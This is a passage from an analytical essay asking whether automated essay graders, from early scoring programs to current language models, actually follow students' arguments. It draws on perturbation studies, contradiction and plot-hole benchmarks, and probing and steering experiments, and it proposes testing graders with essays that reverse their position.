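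A small average change can hide large changes in opposite directions. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), adding distracting statements turned 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so its total score barely moved. But when the essays were reordered, the standard deviation of the score changes was only 0.2 points, so DeBERTa gave most essays nearly the same score before and after.

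The most worrying result is that nearly 80% of essays gained at least a point when their text was repeated once, though the repetition added no new ideas. E-rater had also given inflated scores to essays with repeated paragraphs in 2001. Ravindran and Choi's result suggests that length raised DeBERTa's scores for ordinary essays too.

A grader built on GPT-5 models responded differently to repetition. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) tested a system in which language models look for features of a good answer and a regression turns those features into a score from 1 to 5. The 545 answers averaged only 54 words and came from a test of skills such as teamwork, in which students say how they would handle a situation. Walsh and Ivan both work for the company that runs the test.

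| Edit | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Repeat the answer | 2.82 |
| Restate the scenario at the end | 3.12 |
| Add a stock phrase about being respectful | 3.28 |
| Change 30% of the characters at random | 2.98 |
| Pair the answer with a question about the same skill | 2.38 |
| Pair the answer with a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

The last two edits change the question and leave the answer alone, so the large drops show that this system wasn't scoring only length, vocabulary and grammar. They don't show that it followed the students' reasoning, which isn't needed to recognize that an answer about a quarrel between friends doesn't belong with a question about, say, a budget. Answers paired with a different question about the same skill still averaged 2.38, and only 13% got the lowest score, presumably because they still showed signs of teamwork or whatever skill the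 question was testing.

Walsh and Ivan's results are encouraging for graders built on newer models, because repetition and padding didn't raise scores. But the study used short answers, which don't require students to support a thesis over several paragraphs, so it doesn't show how the system would handle a long argument.

### Once or every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a language model passes a test once and fails it on the next attempt. The questions are easy for people and involve tasks such as counting objects in a picture, following a simple rule or recognizing sarcasm. None involves grading essays, but the study shows how reliable current models are on tasks well within their ability.

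The exam has 136 families of four questions. The questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or the order of clauses. The researchers gave each question to each model six times. From the results, they estimated the chance that a model answers a question correctly on a single try and the chance that it answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

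| Model | Correct on a single try | All sixteen correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The first five models average 85.8% on the stricter measure. Some decline is inevitable, since one wrong answer out of sixteen counts as a failure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were spread at random across questions, it would get all sixteen answers right about 70% of the time (0.978^16). It does much better than that because its mistakes are concentrated on a few questions, which it gets wrong nearly every time.

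These figures probably overstate the problem for text. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, and errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. The nine best models got all sixteen answers right in 83% to 97% of the families without images. People make mistakes too, and individuals were right 90.8% of the time on the 136 original questions from which the researchers made the variants.

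For the models in the study, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. A tester who scores one shuffled essay once can't distinguish a consistent failure from an occasional one. If the score doesn't change, the grader might be unable to detect the disorder, or it might detect it four times out of five and have missed it this time. The tester could check by shuffling the same essay in several different ways and scoring each version several times. Scoring the unedited essay several times would also show how much its score varies by chance.

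Variants also matter because failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in the same family. In most families where one of the top twelve models made a mistake, it got three of the four questions right every time. So a grader that correctly handles one reversed or shuffled essay may still fail on another that looks equally easy to us.

In 8% of the wrong answers, the model either gave the usual solution to a familiar puzzle even though the researchers had changed its key detail, or accepted a false premise. A grader with the same weakness might score a student's letter about computers as if it were the usual one, and overlook the sentence in which the student says something different.

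## Can a grader tell when an essay changes its position?

In a familiar example from the debate over automated grading, a student argues for one position, switches to the opposite one halfway through without acknowledging it, and still gets a good score from the program.

Published criticism is usually more general. The NCTE position statement of 2013 opens with a student's doubt that a computer could measure "reasoning" or a "convincing argument". Hardy (2026) argues in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* that training a model to continue internet text rewards fluency and pattern matching rather than comprehension. Hardy also lists difficulty keeping track of negation among the weaknesses of GPT models, but the study cited for this dates from 2020, long before current models. Hardy's own evidence is a meta-analysis of 890 results on short answers, in which models agreed with people less on reading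 questions than on science questions.

Alexandru Marcoci, a co-author of the study of psychology assignments at three British universities, said in a statement from the University of Cambridge that people judge each essay on its "argumentative and conceptual merits" while AI marks are "statistical predictions". But the study's main evidence was that the models gave too many middling marks, which could happen whether or not they followed the arguments.

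The nearest report from a classroom is an Inside Higher Ed article whose author gave several AI tools a student's essay with a thesis and body that didn't line up very well. The author found that asking for feedback without mentioning a problem was often not enough, but that naming a specific problem could get a reasonable response.

No published experiment seems to have reversed an essay's position halfway through, while keeping everything else as similar as possible, to test whether a grader notices. This may be because researchers seldom score reasoning separately. In *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs*, Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues reviewed 46 studies and found that the traits scored in the studies' datasets mostly concerned rhetoric and language, and few concerned whether the reasoning is sound.

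A reversal of position would be a good test because rubrics for persuasive essays penalize it. A top-scoring GRE issue essay typically needs "a clear and insightful position" and a "well-focused, well-organized analysis" sustained throughout, according to the rubric that Beigman Klebanov and Madnani reproduce. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) reprints the description of a score of 2, which includes essays that are "unclear or seriously limited" in presenting or developing a position.

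### Three versions of one essay

Here is the opening of a short invented essay with three possible endings: "Schools should ban phones. Students read messages during lessons and miss what the teacher says. At lunch, they stare at screens instead of talking to their friends."

| Version | Ending |
|---|---|
| Consistent | Phones make bullying easier, because a cruel photo can reach the whole class in seconds. For these reasons, schools should keep phones out. |
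| Signalled concession | Some believe phones make students safer. However, office staff can reach parents within two minutes. For these reasons, schools should keep phones out. |
| Unmarked reversal | Phones make students safer, because a frightened child can reach worried parents within thirty seconds. For these reasons, schools should let phones in. |

Each version has 50 words, 44 of them distinct, and no grammatical errors. EASY, the grader that uses only length, vocabulary and grammar, would therefore give all three the same raw score, 14.97. E-rater has more features, but its organization feature checks which parts of an essay are present, and each version has a thesis, reasons and a conclusion. Neither program has a feature that compares the position in the first sentence with the position in the last.

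A program can fail this test even if it uses the essay's content. In 2001, Tim McGee, who ran a college writing program, tried out the Intelligent Essay Assessor, which its makers advertised as technology that "understands the meaning of written essays". He altered three sample essays from the company's website and submitted them for scoring, as he recounts in *Taking a Spin on the Intelligent Essay Assessor*.

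McGee first reversed the order of the thirteen sentences in an essay on the heart, and the score stayed the same. He then took an essay on the Great Depression that had earned 5 out of 5 and reversed claims throughout its 24 sentences. The stock market crash now came in 1938, and Roosevelt was a radical who wanted to "diminish opportunity in business". The essay still got a 5. Finally, he scrambled an answer about brain damage until it was close to gibberish. Its content score fell from 7 to 6 out of 10, but its mechanics score rose by a point and its overall score didn't change.

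The program used latent semantic analysis, which gives each word a vector based on the passages where it tends to appear. The method usually adds up the vectors of an essay's words and compares the total with those of other texts. Word order does not affect the total. Words with opposite meanings, such as "expand" and "diminish", tend to appear in similar passages, so swapping one for the other changes the total very little.

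McGee didn't test a change of position, because he reversed claims throughout the history essay rather than only in the second half. He also tried only three essays. But a program has little chance of detecting that an essay has switched sides if its score barely depends on the order of the sentences or on whether the claims are reversed. The approach was still common two decades later. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani wrote in 2020 that most programs for scoring content check how similar an answer is to ones that people scored highly, without explicit reasoning or fact-checking.

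Language models don't have this limitation because their attention layers can use "Schools should ban phones" when processing "schools should let phones in", however many paragraphs separate the two. Whether a model actually makes the comparison depends on its training and instructions. If only five in 1,000 of an encoder model's training essays contain a reversal, learning to detect reversals would hardly improve its predictions. A prompted language model can take the requirement for a clear position directly from the rubric.

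### Three ways to fail

Suppose we develop each of these sentences into a paragraph, as a real student would, and competent readers give the consistent essay a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. If a grader follows the argument and applies a rubric like the GRE's, we'd expect it to give the essay with the concession at least a 4, since answering an objection strengthens a case, and the one with the reversal a 2 or a 3. If the grader only counts features, we'd expect it to give all three a 4, or perhaps give the essay with the concession a 5 if it has learned that "however" is more common in good essays.

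A grader can fail by not detecting a reversal, by detecting it but not lowering the score, or by lowering the score for a concession. The scores alone don't distinguish the first two failures. To tell them apart, the tester can also ask the model, in a separate conversation, what the writer says schools should do in the essay's opening and in its ending, and whether the writer explains any change.

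| Grader | Consistent | Concession | Reversal | Answers about the writer's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the essay and applies the rubric | 4 | 4 or 5 | 2 or 3 | Only the reversal switches sides |
| Doesn't notice the reversal | 4 | 4 | 4 | No version switches sides |
| Notices it but doesn't lower the score | 4 | 4 | 4 | Only the reversal switches sides |
| Mistakes the concession for a reversal | 4 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | The concession and the reversal both switch sides |

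These failures need different fixes. If the model can't find the reversal, rewording the rubric won't help much. If it finds the reversal but gives it no weight, a clearer instruction about keeping to one position might be enough. A grader that lowers scores for concessions is arguably worse than one that misses reversals, because teachers encourage students to address the other side, and many more students do that than contradict themselves.

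Asking the model directly about the writer's position has a weakness, which the Inside Higher Ed article illustrates. The question prompts the model to look for the position, so the model may answer correctly without having compared the two positions when it scored the essay. The tester can partly address this by checking whether the comments the model wrote with its score mention the reversal, although a comment doesn't prove that the reversal affected the score.

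*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) takes this approach with grant proposals. The researchers planted a flaw in a real proposal and had language models review and score it from 1 to 6. Another model then received the review and the exact text of the change, and judged whether the review had identified the flaw or a direct consequence of it. The same method would work for essays, with the reversal as the planted flaw.

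There is some evidence that a language model's verdict can stay the same when the grading criterion is reversed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,000 conversations about health, in which a model judged whether a chatbot's reply met a criterion. The researchers then reversed the criterion and kept the reply the same. For example, if the original criterion rewarded recommending a doctor, the new one rewarded not recommending one. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of the replies written by one chatbot and 32.2% of those written by another.

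The judge may have been responding to whether the reply seemed good in general. An essay grader that did the same might process a reversal in the essay's position and still give it a 4 because it reads well. But the experiment reversed the criterion rather than the text, and it didn't involve essays, so it only shows that this kind of failure is possible.

A fair test would also need many topics and essays that switch in each direction. A model biased toward banning phones might give a lower score to an essay that ends in favor of allowing them, whatever position the essay started with. Including essays that first argue for allowing phones and then for banning them would expose that bias.

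The test should include far more consistent essays and concessions than reversals, because false alarms can outnumber correct flags when reversals are rare. Suppose 10 essays in 1,000 switch sides, and a grader flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It would flag 9 reversals and 99 other essays, so about 8% of its flags would be right. If every flag lowered the score, 99 students would lose marks for a mistake they hadn't made.

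### Contradictions in documents

Researchers have tested whether language models can find contradictions in text other than essays. For *CONTRADOC*, Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023) collected 449 documents that contradict themselves and 442 that don't, taken from news articles, stories and Wikipedia. They had GPT-4 write statements that contradicted something in a document, then inserted each statement or used it to replace the original sentence. They used software to filter out changes that made the text less fluent, and two people checked each remaining document. Because the text still reads smoothly, these documents are more like an essay that changes its position without signaling it than shuffled essays are.

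One of the eight types of contradiction is a change of opinion. In the researchers' example, a doctor calls a project "a breakthrough" in one place but dislikes it in another, saying it had no impact. The four models they tested, including GPT-4, were much better at finding contradictions about facts than about emotions or opinions. GPT-4 did best and could outperform people, but the researchers still considered it unreliable.

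These results suggest that a change of position could be harder for a model to find than a wrong date. But a reversal in an essay should be easier to find than the contradictions in this collection, because several paragraphs may conflict with the essay's thesis, while each document in the collection has only one contradictory sentence. The models tested are also several generations old.

A model can answer "yes" when asked whether a document contradicts itself without having found the actual contradiction. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, therefore had models identify the contradictory sentences. They point out that a model could score well by listing every sentence in the document, so they also measured how many of the listed sentences were contradictory.

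Tan and colleagues asked a model to list sentences as evidence of a contradiction, deleted those sentences and asked it to look again, then had it review the full list. This improved the evidence that GPT-4o and a Llama model produced, but no method was clearly best at deciding whether a document contradicted itself. The equivalent for an essay grader would be to ask it for the sentence that states the original position and the one that abandons it.

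### Plot holes

Stories are a harder test because finding a plot hole can require working out what follows from several events. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) took short stories by human writers and used language models to change a fact partway through. For example, a character might be an only child in the first act but have a brother in the later acts. They kept the original first act and took the later acts from a version of the story in which the fact had never been true. At least three people checked each altered story, and about 70% passed. The final test had 207 altered stories and 207 originals, averaging 731 words.

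The models had to say whether each story contained an error and, if so, identify the sentences with the error and the ones they contradicted. The table gives the share of correct yes-or-no answers and a stricter score that also requires identifying the right sentences. A program that always answers "no error" scores about half on both measures, because about half the stories have none. The longer stories, from a separate set of 200, average 2,703 words.

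| | Short stories: yes or no | Short stories: right places | Longer stories: yes or no | Longer stories: right places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| English majors | 0.76 | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |

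On the short stories, which are about as long as a student essay, the best model did as well as nine undergraduate English majors who read a sample of 50. On the longer ones, no model did much better than a program that always answers "no error". Giving the models more time to reason rarely helped. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are better read as a minimum for current models.

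The models often flagged errors that weren't there, for example by treating a character's bluff as a contradiction. The students rarely did this, but they overlooked details. If graders behave similarly, we expect models to penalize legitimate concessions more often than people do, and people to miss more reversals.

Ahuja and colleagues also tested a simpler program that looked for contradictions by comparing a story's sentences two at a time, although two sentences that seem to conflict on their own can make sense in context. The program had been 91% accurate on a standard test of sentence pairs, but on the short stories its yes-or-no score was 0.53 and its stricter score was 0.04.

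A grading program has to keep track of who holds each view, not just find conflicting sentences, to tell a concession from a reversal. In the essay with the concession, "Phones make students safer" conflicts with the case for a ban unless the reader knows that "some believe" it and that the writer goes on to answer them.

### Scoring students' reasoning

*Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* (Peczuh, Ashok Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this ability on student essays. Seven graduate students rated 500 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. They used a five-level scale for each of six subskills, including the use of counterarguments and the avoidance of logical fallacies. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa.

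With only the rubric, GPT-5 reached an alpha of 0.49. Adding three sample essays for each level raised it to 0.54. A small Llama model, trained on some of the human ratings, reached 0.61. It was the only one to pass the researchers' threshold of 0.6, which they had set below the usual 0.8 because critical thinking is hard to rate. The table shows the Llama model's results for each subskill, along with the agreement among the first four human raters.

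| Subskill | Llama and people | Among people |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesizing multiple sources | 0.740 | 1.00 |
| Using facts and opinions | 0.555 | 0.57 |
| Avoiding logical fallacies | 0.411 | 0.79 |
| Drawing conclusions | 0.382 | 0.75 |
| Using counterarguments | 0.315 | 0.70 |
| Evaluating the strength of evidence | 0.234 | 0.68 |

The model did much worse than the raters on four of the six subskills, though the gaps are uncertain because the human figures come from only ten essays. For strength of evidence, the model gave every essay the most common rating. That rating was correct 77% of the time, but giving it to every essay shows no ability to tell strong evidence from weak.

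The result for counterarguments matters most here, because a grader that can't recognize a counterargument may mistake it for the writer's own view. But low agreement doesn't show that the model made this mistake. It might have recognized the counterarguments but rated the students' responses to them differently than people did. It also had few good examples to learn from, since 231 of the 500 essays contained no counterargument and another 113 had only a vague one.

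Peczuh and colleagues describe one error that closely resembles the critics' example. When rating logical fallacies in an essay about exploring Venus, a version of the Llama model gave too much weight to the number of citations, missed contradictions in the conclusion, and rated the essay one level too high. So a language model can miss a contradiction in a real student's essay, but this is a single case, and the model is far smaller than the best current ones. The researchers didn't report whether GPT-5 made the same mistake.

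### Would a human rater notice?

The test assumes that competent raters would give a lower score to an essay that switches sides, but they might not always notice the switch. According to the test-preparation company PowerScore, a GRE rater usually scores about ten essays in 25 minutes. Li, Raheja and Kumar cite psychological research from the early 1990s in which readers struggled to find contradictions in unfamiliar, informative texts, especially when the conflicting statements were far apart. Even the English majors in the plot-hole study, who weren't scoring essays under time pressure, got about a quarter of the stories wrong.

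A reversed thesis should be easier to catch than a plot hole. Ahuja and colleagues deliberately changed facts of only moderate importance, while a rater scoring a persuasive essay looks for its main position. But a rater who has settled on a score by the second paragraph may skim the ending, and an unmarked reversal has no "however" or "on the other hand" to draw attention to it. How often raters miss such reversals seems to be unknown.

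If raters do miss reversals, a program that lowered the score for a reversal would get a lower kappa than one that missed it too. The same is true of false claims that raters ignore. An encoder model trained on these raters' scores would learn not to penalize reversals.

A tester could check for this by giving the three versions to two groups of raters, one working at the normal pace and the other with as much time as they want. Neither group should know what the test is about, since people who expect a flaw will look for one. If only the unhurried group gives the reversed essay a lower score, a program that doesn't lower it is scoring like raters under time pressure rather than raters who read carefully.

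## Do a grader's explanations and inner workings show comprehension?

A prompted language model can explain its scores, and if its developers have released its weights, researchers can also inspect the calculations that produced the scores. Both kinds of evidence could help distinguish a grader that understands an essay from one that only predicts its score, but both are easy to misread.

### Comparing a model's reasons with a rater's

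*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) compared the reasons seven models gave for their scores with those of a certified rater for the AP Chinese exam. Thirty American college students had each written an email in Chinese about the changing climate where they lived. The models received the scoring guide and some scored samples, then scored each email from 0 to 6 and explained the score.

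To compare two rationales, the researchers used a program that turns a text into a vector, then calculated the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{X\cdot Y}{\|X\|\,\|Y\|}$$

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Texts about similar things usually get similar vectors.

| Model | Kappa with the rater | Similarity of reasons when scores matched | Similarity when scores differed by one point |
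|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.58 (one email) |
| o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

For six of the seven models in Hua and colleagues' study, the reasons were slightly more alike when the scores differed by a point than when they matched. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the reasons were consistently more alike when the scores matched. The reasons were less alike when the scores were two points apart, but a gap that large occurred on only two to four emails for each of four models. GPT-4o had the highest kappa, and o1's scores agreed with the rater's much less, yet o1's reasons were more like the rater's than GPT-4o's were.

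A similarity of 0.6 is hard to interpret because the second human rater's reasons weren't available, so we don't know how similar two people's reasons would be. The researchers also deleted common words before making the vectors, using a standard list that includes "not". "The ideas are connected" and "the ideas are not connected" both become "ideas connected". Praise and criticism can therefore produce the same vector, which makes similarity a poor test of whether two graders judged an essay the same way.

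Asking a second model to confirm the first one's reasons wouldn't help much, because the two may share a mistake. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of graduate students' English writing, found that models' scores almost always agreed more with each other than with people's scores.

### Rubrics that a model writes for itself

In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) had the open-weight model Mixtral write its own rules for grading 12 middle-school science questions. In one question, a girl drops red-coated candies into cold, room-temperature and hot water, and students must explain what the water and dye particles do. The human rubric requires an answer to identify both kinds of particle and explain that they move faster in hotter water.

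The researchers counted how many of Mixtral's rules matched human ones and how many of the human rules Mixtral covered. They found a notable gap between the two sets of rules. Giving Mixtral a general human rubric narrowed the gap, but giving it scored answers did not, and seemed to lead it to use shortcuts.

Xiaoming Zhai, a co-author, described one of these shortcuts to the University of Georgia. If a student mentions a rise in temperature, the model scores the answer as if the student understands that the particles speed up, even if the student never wrote that. This is a basic failure to track claims, because the grader credits the student with a claim that isn't in the answer.

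According to the university, Mixtral's accuracy was 33.5% without human rubrics and just over 50% with them. The test answers were spread evenly over two or three levels, so guessing would have got at least a third right. We can learn little about how a good grader works from rules written by a model that grades no better than chance. Mixtral also wrote those rules because the researchers asked for them, and we don't know whether it used them when it scored.

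### Is the stated reason the cause?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. A language model can write a plausible explanation that isn't faithful. Its training text includes many comments on essays, so it is likely to write "the argument needs more development" after giving a 3, whatever lowered the score. A rationale written before the score can influence the score, but the model might have given the same one without it.

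A tester can check whether a rationale gives the real reason for a score by changing the feature it cites and scoring the essay again. If a grader gives a letter about phones a 3 with the rationale that it "ignores the other side", the tester can replace a minor sentence with a reply to an objection, keeping the length the same. If the score rises over repeated trials, the stated reason was probably a real cause. The tester should also change things the rationale didn't mention. If replacing slang with formal wording raises the score more, the rationale left out something important.

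*What is Good?* (2026) used this method on literary writing. The study collected a DeepSeek model's reasoning about 30 texts of varying quality to identify the features the model treated as important, then damaged some of those features in the better texts. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the model's ratings only slightly, while damaging structure or voice lowered them much more. These changes in ratings are better evidence of what the model responds to than its reasoning alone, though an edit that damages a writer's voice may also damage other features.

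An essay's wording could plausibly affect its score without being mentioned in the grader's explanation. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama and Qwen models gave lower scores to essays with informal or non-native phrasing. If a model lowers a score because of phrasing but its feedback is to "strengthen the evidence", the student will work on the wrong thing.

Even an explanation that accurately reflects a model's reasoning may show that the reasoning is bad. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) includes a model's review of a critique in moral philosophy. The original argument claimed to derive an "ought" from an "is", and the critique objected that one of its premises already contained an "ought". The model went through the critique's centrality, strength, correctness and clarity, then called the critique excellent. The researchers considered this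 a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches the wrong conclusion without much thought. An orderly list of reasons is therefore weak evidence that a model has assessed an argument.

Another approach is to make the explanation part of the calculation. In *EssayCBM*, Chaudhary, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a grader that scores eight writing concepts and then computes the grade from those scores. A teacher who disagrees with a concept score can change it and see the new grade. We know exactly how the concept scores led to the grade, but the system still predicts each concept score from the essay, and it could do that using a proxy such as length.

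### Defining a concept without being able to use it

A rationale may use terms such as "thesis" and "counterargument" correctly. We normally assume that a person who can explain these terms can also recognize examples of them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can't assume this about a language model.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" starts from the observation that people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong, so a few well-chosen questions can reveal the mistake. The paper calls such a set of questions a keystone. A model that can misunderstand a concept in ways no person would may answer the keystone questions correctly and still lack the concept. The paper calls this Potemkin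 understanding, after the villages that were only facades.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they then failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 27.5% |
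| Generate | Construct a game in which one player has a choice that is always best | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 40% |

The paper reports the first figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate on yes-or-no questions, so that random guessing would score 1. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly said that they didn't rhyme.

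A second experiment tested whether models were consistent. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate query. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61 and o3-mini 0.03. In a third experiment, the models wrote new questions, answered them, sometimes wrongly on purpose, and graded the answers. About 31% of the time, the grade didn't match whether the model had meant the answer to be right or wrong. o3-mini did no better than average in this experiment.

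These results call for caution, partly because defining a concept may be too easy a test to serve as the keystone. Many students can recite the definition of a metaphor and still fail to spot one. Mancoridis and colleagues found that adding classification questions to the keystone helped only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered all ten further questions correctly, and a model that is right 90% of the time would pass on only 35% of concepts (0.9^10).

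The claim that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes also needs more support, because the researchers based it on examples and didn't give the tasks to a comparison group of people. Some of the answers are debatable too. For the psychology questions, experts decided whether Reddit posts showed a particular bias, so a model that disagreed with them may have understood the bias but interpreted the post differently.

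All the models are also old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. The experiments still show that a model can define a concept correctly and still fail to apply it. A fluent comment about counterarguments therefore doesn't prove that a grader can find them, though these results don't show that today's graders can't.

The same tests would work for the concepts that essay graders need. This version uses the letter about phones, in which the writer either answers an objection or switches sides without warning.

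| Task | Thesis | Counterargument |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Explain what a thesis is | Explain what a counterargument is |
| Classify | Pick out the sentence that states the writer's position | Decide whether the claim that phones make students safer is the writer's own view |
| Generate | Write an opening that takes a clear side on phones | Write an objection to banning phones |
| Edit | Rewrite the ending so that it fits the opening | Turn the reversal into a concession with as few changes as possible |
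| Grade | Score the letter before and after the edit | Score the letter before and after the edit |

The claim about safety belongs to other people in the concession and to the writer in the reversal. A model that classifies it the same way in both has failed to use the concept, even if it can define the concept well. If a model passes the first four tasks but its score doesn't change, it has the concept but isn't applying it when it grades. Having teachers do the same tasks would show how many of the model's mistakes people would also make.

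### Reading a score from inside the model

A linear probe is a simple way to find out what information a model's internal vectors contain. For essays, it works like this:

1. Give the model an essay with grading instructions, and record the vector in one layer at the last token, just before the model writes its score.
2. Do the same with many other essays that people have scored.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the human scores from the numbers in the vectors.
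4. Use it to predict the scores of essays left out of the regression.
5. Repeat the process for every layer.

The probe's prediction is a weighted sum like Page's, with the model's internal numbers in place of his counts. Researchers usually report $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

A vector may contain thousands of numbers, so chance patterns are a bigger problem than they were with Page's thirty counts. Researchers therefore shuffle the human scores among the essays and repeat the whole procedure. If the probe does about as well with the shuffled scores, it has found only chance patterns.

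Earlier studies examined neural graders with other methods. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) estimated how much each word contributed to the score and found that the graders treated an essay as a "word-soup", in which a few words mattered and their order had little effect. According to Huang and colleagues, Fiacco and colleagues (2023) matched parts of a grader's internal activity with groups of features that people can understand.

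This kind of matching can be hard to interpret. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) found that DeBERTa's scores for conventions had little relation to the features the researchers had linked to conventions. The graders may have relied on broader qualities that go with correct spelling and grammar, or the researchers' error counts may have been too crude.

*From Texts to Scores* (Zuo, You and colleagues, 2026) probed eight language models on two collections of English essays and one of Brazilian essays in Portuguese. Information about an essay's quality emerged gradually from layer to layer. A weighted sum of a model's activations was enough to extract most of it, since more complex probes did only marginally better. Probes trained on one essay question also worked to some extent on others, even when the rubrics differed.

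Huang and colleagues probed 25 small open-weight models on 75 answers from a Taiwanese test of English. On average, the best layer's $R^2$ was 0.77 for essays, 0.63 for emails and 0.43 for short answers. The probes beat a shuffled-score baseline in all 25 models for essays, but in only nine for short answers. The information also tended to fade before the model wrote its score. The last layer typically kept about two-thirds of the best layer's $R^2$, and in 14 of the 75 combinations of model and task, predictions from the last layer were worse than guessing the average.

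An $R^2$ of 0.77, like a high kappa, could come largely from length and grammar, so it doesn't show that the model can judge an essay's quality. A more informative test would be to train a probe to separate essays that switch sides from essays that answer an objection, with both groups matched for length and vocabulary. If the probe worked on new topics, the model would at least contain the information a reader needs to notice the switch.

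### From encoding to use

A probe can find information in a model even if that information doesn't affect the model's score, just as a school database can list birthdays that don't affect students' grades. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the score changes.

Huang and colleagues did this with a method called steering. For example, they found a "grammar direction" by taking the average vector for good answers and subtracting the average vector for versions with damaged grammar. They added this direction to the vectors in one layer while the model graded a damaged answer, and measured the change in its expected score. A model that gives a 40% probability to a 3 and 60% to a 4 has an expected score of 3.6.

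The directions seemed to act mostly on one shared measure of quality. If the model judged each criterion separately, the grammar direction should raise the score most when an essay's grammar is damaged, and the vocabulary direction when its vocabulary is. But the matching direction raised the score by only 0.007 points more than a mismatched one, less than 2% of its effect. A shared measure isn't necessarily a sign of poor comprehension, because human raters' scores for different traits also tend to be correlated.

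The models encoded something about the relevance of the argument, the criterion closest to an essay's content, since its direction was among the most distinct from the others. But adding that direction had no detectable effect on the score. Adding the direction for spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models' scores may depend more on surface features than on the information about quality that a probe can find.

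This pattern is weak evidence that current graders ignore the argument, although critics who hold that view would expect it. The direction for argument relevance came from only 12 pairs of essays. All 25 models were base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions, and their scores typically correlated with the human scores at only about .41. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing such models, points out that a base model's wrong answer may not reflect its ability, because the model may not be attempting the task.

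*Represented but misread* (2026) argues that later training also changes how models use the information they encode. The researchers studied this partly by swapping internal activity at different layers while models judged whether negated statements were true. A chatbot could therefore use information that its base version encodes but ignores, or ignore information that its base version uses.

Zuo and colleagues found individual "essay scoring neurons" whose activity rose and fell with essay scores and whose behavior was sensitive to intervention. This goes further than a probe, but a neuron that tracks the overall score could be responding to the essay's length, so we still need to find out what information it carries.

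To test how a model grades an essay that reverses its position, the tester would first use a probe to find a direction in the model's internal vectors that separates reversals from concessions across many topics. Then, while the model grades a new reversal, the tester would shift the vectors along that direction to the values typical of a consistent essay, without changing the text. A random shift of the same size would serve as a control.

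| Can a probe find the reversal? | Does changing that information raise the score? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not tested | The model lacks the information, or holds it in a form the probe can't find |
| Yes | No | The model encodes the reversal but doesn't use it in the score |
| Yes | Yes, and the random shift doesn't | The model uses the reversal in the score |

The last result would be strong evidence against the critics' claim that a grader can't take account of a writer's position, though it wouldn't satisfy people who want a human reader. The middle result would support the critics even if the grader's kappa were high. Supporters of the agreement view could still say that only the scores matter, but they'd have less reason to expect accurate scores on essays where the usual proxies fail.

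Outside researchers can run this experiment on open-weight models. Only the developers can run it on Claude, GPT and other models whose weights are secret, so everyone else has to rely on scores, comments and edits to the essays.

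## Could a program pass every test and still not understand?

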